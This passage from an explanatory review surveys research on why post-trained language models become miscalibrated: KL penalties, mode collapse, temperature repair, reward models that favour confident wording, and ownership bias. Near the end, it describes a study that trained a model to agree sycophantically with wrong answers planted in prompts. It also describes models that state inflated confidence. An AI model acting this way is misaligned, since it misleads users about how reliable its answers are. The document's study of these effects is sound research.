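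Collapse at the optimum comes from the shape of $\pi^*$, which depends on the rewards, the reference model and $\beta$. A popular explanation instead blames the direction of the KL divergence. The penalty averages over the trained model's own answers, and textbooks call this version "mode-seeking" because a bell curve fitted this way to data with two peaks tends to settle on one of them. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is flexible enough to fit both. If $\pi^*$ has several peaks, a model that reaches it will have them too.

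For random-number requests like janus's, the formula predicts no collapse if every number from 0 to 100 earns the same reward, as Christiano assumed. But a learned reward model is unlikely to score them all exactly alike. Suppose it scores 97 just 0.1 higher than the rest. At $\beta=0.02$, the odds of 97 over any other number grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. Starting from an even spread, 97 would reach a probability of about 60%. A small error in the reward model could therefore give an RLHF model a favourite number, though this cannot explain janus's own result, which did not involve RLHF.

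GX-Chen and colleagues also tested equal rewards by training a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to write either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. They repeated the training with several values of $\beta$. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The formula does not predict this collapse, because at the optimum every run would keep the starting model's odds of 1 over 2, and no run would settle on 2.

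d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe a mechanism that could account for it. Training reinforces only the answers that the model happens to sample. An answer with a slight early lead turns up more often, gets more reinforcement and then turns up more often still. A rare answer may drop out of the samples, and after that nothing reinforces it. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for their path-finding models. Without a KL penalty, the spread over correct steps moves further from even on average, and this continues after the model has stopped making mistakes. In their experiments the model ended up with one path for each pair of start and target.

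GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good but unlikely answers until the optimum gives all good answers the same probability. In many of their runs, the model then kept both numbers. The method addresses lost variety but doesn't correct miscalibration. In the 70/30 example, it would give A and B 50% each if both counted as good.

### What happens when β varies

Wang and colleagues also analyse training with a KL penalty. They find that the penalty preserves variety if the base model is reasonably capable, but reduces accuracy. Their result has the same form as $\pi^*$, with each step's base-model probability multiplied by an exponential factor that grows with the step's chance of leading to a valid path. The trained model therefore keeps valid steps that were already plausible under the base model, but the penalty also prevents it from making much use of valid steps that had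 very little probability. The researchers confirmed the trade-off between variety and accuracy with a one-layer transformer on a 100-node graph, where stronger penalties kept more distinct paths and lowered training accuracy.

In October 2026, d'Aliberti and colleagues published a larger test, with six values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.3. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, so the results are not about human preferences. They measured variety as the chance that two correct answers to a problem are different solutions, and success as the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct.

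One task was to choose ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional targets. The untrained model's variety was 0.91. Training without a penalty reduced variety to zero and gave a success rate of 0.53, while training with $\beta=0.3$ gave a variety of 0.93 and a success rate of 0.83. Another task was algebra that the model could solve by different sequences of steps. On that task, $\beta=0.3$ raised variety only from zero to 0.10 and cut success from 0.46 to 0.21. The success rates without a penalty are averages of just two runs, but the contrast between the tasks is large. This contrast fits the theory of Wang and colleagues if the small model was already good at the snack task and still had a lot to learn about algebra.

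The sweep is also hard to reconcile with a model that has reached $\pi^*$. All correct answers earned the same reward, so at $\pi^*$ the variety among them should not depend on $\beta$. Stronger penalties nevertheless generally preserved more of that variety, plausibly because the penalty counteracts the feedback from sampling, an effect that the formula for $\pi^*$ leaves out.

A model can give varied correct answers and still be miscalibrated. Huang and colleagues measured calibration on 22,267 questions after DPO training with three values of $\beta$. ECE was 0.389 at $\beta=0.05$, 0.377 at 0.10 and 0.370 at 0.20, so quadrupling $\beta$ removed only about a twentieth of the calibration error. The share of answers that they counted as confident hallucinations fell from 7.6% to 7.2%. If the reference model had been calibrated and training had reached the optimum, the same change would have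 cut the log odds added by the reward to a quarter. Training may have stopped well short of the optimum, or much of the error may already have been in the reference model. The penalty also preserves any miscalibration that SFT introduced, because it holds the model near its reference.

Developers still have reasons to keep $\beta$ low. Lambert reports that a small fixed $\beta$ is now usual, and that many recipes for reasoning models and agents have no KL penalty. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and the recipe for Kimi K3 does not include a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and they set $\beta$ to zero. Lambert adds that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models, so these developers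 have less need for the penalty's original function, but removing it also removes its side benefit for variety.

### Limits of the theory

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes the optimum, but real training stops before reaching it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that under idealized training, the log odds between two answers drift at a rate proportional to their difference in reward. The length of training then plays much the same role as $1/\beta$, so a run that stops early adds less overconfidence than the optimum would. Lambert also cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the starting model, even without a penalty. In the experiment with 1 and 2, however, the runs collapsed further than they would have at the optimum. The percentages in the 70/30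 and 80/20 examples are therefore not forecasts for any particular model.

The formula gives the probability of each whole answer to a training prompt, not the model's confidence in the answer's conclusion. Researchers usually measure calibration on questions that are new to the model. Its probabilities for A, B, C and D on a new exam question depend on how the network generalizes, which the formula does not determine. Two models could earn the same reward in training, one by learning to write "probably" when unsure and the other by learning to raise the score of the leading token, but the second would be overconfident on the exam.

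## Experiments on training stages and on rewards for confidence

If RLHF only sharpened a model's probabilities, a single temperature adjustment would restore its calibration on multiple-choice questions. An early experiment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* nearly achieved this with a temperature of 2.5. The paper also noted a parallel with gender bias, on which RLHF models had scored much like a base model sampled at a lower temperature. In later tests, however, a single temperature corrected only part of the miscalibration.

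### Repair by temperature and by further training

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tested four open-weight models on questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks. Three had gone through DPO. The researchers classed the fourth, Vicuna-7B, as an RLHF model, although its developers describe only supervised fine-tuning. They tried to restore calibration in two ways, by fitting a temperature to held-out questions and by further fine-tuning with log loss on 3,000 questions and their correct answers. The table gives the ECE of each model's top answer.

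| Model | As released | With a fitted temperature | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu version) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

The temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the error. Fine-tuning removed more and raised accuracy by one to four points. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike, but fine-tuning mostly lowered confidence in the wrong ones.

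Part of that advantage probably came from practice on the same benchmarks. On a fourth benchmark that the researchers left out of fine-tuning, the temperature did slightly better than fine-tuning for two of the four models. Applying log loss to more of the text did not always help either. When the researchers also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, accuracy on the original benchmarks rose above 80% for three models, but their ECE was between 0.09 and 0.10.

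The figures for the four released models overstate the typical loss of calibration. Xiao and colleagues picked these models because they were notably miscalibrated, and found that Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predicted a separate temperature for every token. On three benchmarks, this improved the calibration of models after RLHF by 10% to 50% over earlier calibration methods. RLHF therefore seems to sharpen some predictions more than others, since separate temperatures should have brought little benefit if it had sharpened them all equally.

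### Changing only the entropy term

Slocum and colleagues came closest to a causal test of the entropy-loss explanation. They trained several copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through SFT, all on the same preference data. They used ordinary DPO for one copy and strengthened only the entropy term of the KL penalty for the others. They then measured the probabilities of the letters A to D on MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

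DPO left the model clearly worse calibrated than it was at the start. As the entropy term grew, the calibration error fell to its starting level and then below it, while accuracy stayed about the same as with DPO. Values of the entropy term slightly above DPO's improved both accuracy and calibration. Only this term differed between the copies of the model, so the spread of the distribution must control much of this model's calibration error.

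It is less certain that DPO harmed calibration only by reducing the spread. A stronger entropy term acts like a higher temperature, so it would reduce overconfidence from any source. This may be why some copies ended up better calibrated than the model they started from. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the ordinary temperature also corrects this narrowing well for one-letter answers. The test covered one small model and used DPO, not PPO.

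### Supervised fine-tuning compared with rewards for correct answers

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same 35,000 examples from seven benchmarks to compare SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to each prompt. They trained each copy with one method for 1,600 steps and used no human preferences. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each DPO pair contrasted a correct answer with a wrong or empty one.

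| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model as released) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The paper concludes that GRPO and DPO cause overconfidence, but both lowered ECE. The researchers attribute the fall to better accuracy. The released model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the averages show that further reinforcement learning failed to repair calibration, but not that reinforcement learning caused the original miscalibration. GLM-4 9B, another released model in the study, had an ECE of only 0.016 to 0.086 on the four classification benchmarks.

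The detailed results on trivia questions are more informative. After the model answered a question, the researchers asked it whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as its confidence. They sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups. After SFT, two neighbouring groups with accuracies of 44% and 64% had average confidences of 46% and 64%. After GRPO, a group with 44% accuracy had an average confidence of 1%, and the next group, with 67% accuracy, had an average confidence of 96%.

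The 70/30 example predicts this result. GRPO also rewarded correct verdicts of "Yes" or "No", so the best policy was to always give the likelier verdict. Accordingly, the model's confidence jumped from near zero to near one at about 50% accuracy. In the released model the jump came earlier, and a group with 34% accuracy already had a confidence of 98%. After GRPO, the four lowest groups had a confidence of zero, although 14% to 30% of their answers were right. A reward for sounding sure would have raised confidence in those groups too. The pattern supports the entropy-loss explanation, though only for checkable rewards.

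Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) also used checkable rewards in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples each of commonsense questions and content moderation. On the commonsense questions, SFT reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.168 to 0.060, while GRPO without a KL penalty reduced it only to 0.148. GRPO reached higher accuracy, at 83.8% compared with 81.3% for SFT. SFT also gave the lower ECE on two datasets not used for training.

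The comparison is confounded because the SFT models answered immediately, while the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning first. The starting models were also already extremely overconfident. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from them, at least 94% of the samples gave the final choice a probability above 0.99, so reinforcement learning had almost no answers with lower confidence to favour.

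To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different answer, taken from another example in the dataset. The final choice changed in 92% to 100% of cases, and its probability was again close to 1. The reasoning has already determined the choice by the time the model names it, so the probability of the answer token measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer rather than how likely that answer is to be right.

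Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can still make an overconfident model more overconfident. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tracked it on competition mathematics problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence, measured as ECE counted only where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 even though reasoning accuracy improved.

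### Calibration over meanings

Sample agreement groups answers by meaning. Because each sample includes its own reasoning, this measure avoids the problem that Yaldiz and colleagues found with the final token. Nakkiran and colleagues used it on open-ended questions and found that base models were very well calibrated, although their training had scored only individual tokens. Many post-trained models, however, were overconfident.

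This matters for the entropy-loss explanation because a model can lose variety in its wording without losing any in its answers. If tuning had only taught the models to word the answer "Paris" in one standard way, the share of samples that mean Paris would not have changed. Models become more overconfident on this measure only if their samples agree more on an answer or their accuracy falls.

More agreement among a model's samples can improve or worsen its calibration. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 60% of its samples on every question. Its most common answer is always right, but its confidence is only 60%, so it is underconfident by 40 points. Training that raised agreement to 100% would make it perfectly calibrated. If the most common answer were right on only 60% of the questions, the same training would make the model overconfident by 40 points.

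### Reward models that favour high confidence scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct support for the reward explanation in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, a study of stated confidence. They first asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering commonsense questions. Models trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high scores, while the SFT models they were trained from used more of the scale.

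To test whether reward models were responsible, they took pairs of better and worse answers from a benchmark for reward models, added an instruction to state a confidence, and attached random confidence scores to the answers, from 0 to 3 for low and from 7 to 10 for high. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence copy, even if the answer was the worse of its pair. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse answer had high confidence, the reward models rated the worse answer higher much more often than before the scores were added.

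Leng and colleagues then changed PPO in two ways. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model to prefer high scores on the better answers and low scores on the worse ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and removes the stated confidence before scoring the answer. It then computes the reward as

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

where $\hat r$ is the score of the bare answer, $\Delta$ a running average of such scores and $s$ the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above the average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence, and an answer one point below the average loses 0.8. Stating 50% changes nothing. Neither method needs to know which answers are correct, since the reward model's judgement of quality stands in for correctness.

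The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B when it answered commonsense questions without reasoning. In ordinary PPO, the training prompts did not ask for a confidence score.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO with some prompts that ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
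| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

Ordinary PPO had mixed effects on calibration in Leng and colleagues' experiments, although they write that it made calibration worse. For Llama 3 8B, it lowered ECE in nine of twelve comparisons (six datasets, each with and without reasoning). For Mistral-7B without reasoning, it raised ECE on five of the six datasets, mostly by very little.

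The biased reward gets a fairer test when some training prompts ask for a confidence score, because the reward can then depend on those scores. In the table, the ECE of the model trained this way almost equals its share of wrong answers, so it stated nearly full confidence all the time. Its ECE was higher than with ordinary PPO in nine of the twelve comparisons for Llama 3 8B. The biased reward can therefore make a model state too much confidence, but only if training prompts elicit statements of confidence.

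The two corrections lowered ECE without making the confidence scores much more informative. An AUROC of 0.56 or 0.58 is barely better than guessing, so the models mostly learned to state lower confidence. Llama 3 8B solved about one in ten school mathematics problems when it answered without reasoning, and its ECE on them stayed above 0.80 with both methods.

### Whether raters mark down doubt

Reward models learn from human comparisons, so the bias may begin with the raters. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for it in the data used to train a public reward model. The raters penalized expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", which appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. They did not reward expressions of certainty, which were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%.

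The reward model exaggerated this pattern. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". The average scores were 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of doubt. Since these replies contained no answer, the differences in score came from the wording alone.

Raters may have rejected hedged answers in the preference data because their content was worse. In a separate test of nine released models, Zhou and colleagues found that answers expressing doubt were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers expressing certainty. The differences in the preference data are small, and the comparison does not control for correctness.

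A penalty for doubt is enough to make a model sound too sure, because readers treat a plain answer as a confident one. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 participants relied on plain answers about 90% of the time, as often as on answers that claimed certainty. Zhou and colleagues also compared OpenAI's older models. The base model davinci and the SFT model text-davinci-002 expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF model text-davinci-003 did the reverse. The change therefore appeared after SFT, although OpenAI may have changed other things between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

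### From stated confidence to token probabilities

A reward model scores only the text of an answer. If a model writes "A, confidence 9", the 9 is part of that text, so a bonus for high numbers makes the 9 more likely. With a small $\beta$, even a modest bonus could raise its odds greatly, as in the earlier example of the number 97.

The same bonus does not favour A over B, because "A, confidence 9" and "B, confidence 9" both receive it. It can change the probabilities of the letters only indirectly, for example if training the model to sound sure alters parts of the network that also produce the letters.

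Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, looked for such a side effect in Qwen3-8B. Training rewarded the model for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompts, with a smaller bonus for confident wording. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the ECE of the letter probabilities rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, well within chance variation. This is consistent with a weak or absent indirect effect. But the training was short, the model often corrected the planted answers at first, and hedging was also slightly rewarded, so longer training without a reward for hedging could have a larger effect.

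### Confidence in a model's own answers

In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues proposed a different source of overconfidence, which they call ownership bias. They showed tuned models the same question and answer, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options of each MMLU question.

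Across six open-weight models, average confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own. The difference was 15.8 points for the probability of the word "true", 18.1 for a stated percentage and 26.8 for a choice among phrases from "very low" to "very high". ECE was higher by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261, respectively. The size of the bias varied greatly, and in Llama 3.1 70B both kinds of stated confidence rose by less than three points. GPT-5.2 also showed the bias, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

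Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats its own reply as evidence, since it would normally have given a different answer if it had assigned another a higher probability. This is the opposite of sycophancy, in which a model defers to the user. A simple remedy is therefore to move the answer into the user's message before asking for the model's confidence.

Presenting the answers as the user's reduces the model's overconfidence but leaves much of it in place. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences should add up to 100%. Their sum averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

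Ownership bias also cannot explain the original finding about GPT-4, because a model assigns probabilities to the letters before it answers. In the separate test of those probabilities described earlier, ECE rose by an average of 13.1 points without the chat format, and the format added only 2.7 points more. Entropy loss remains a candidate explanation for the 13.1-point rise, which is about five-sixths of the total. As with GPT-4, the comparison does not separate the effects of SFT and preference training.
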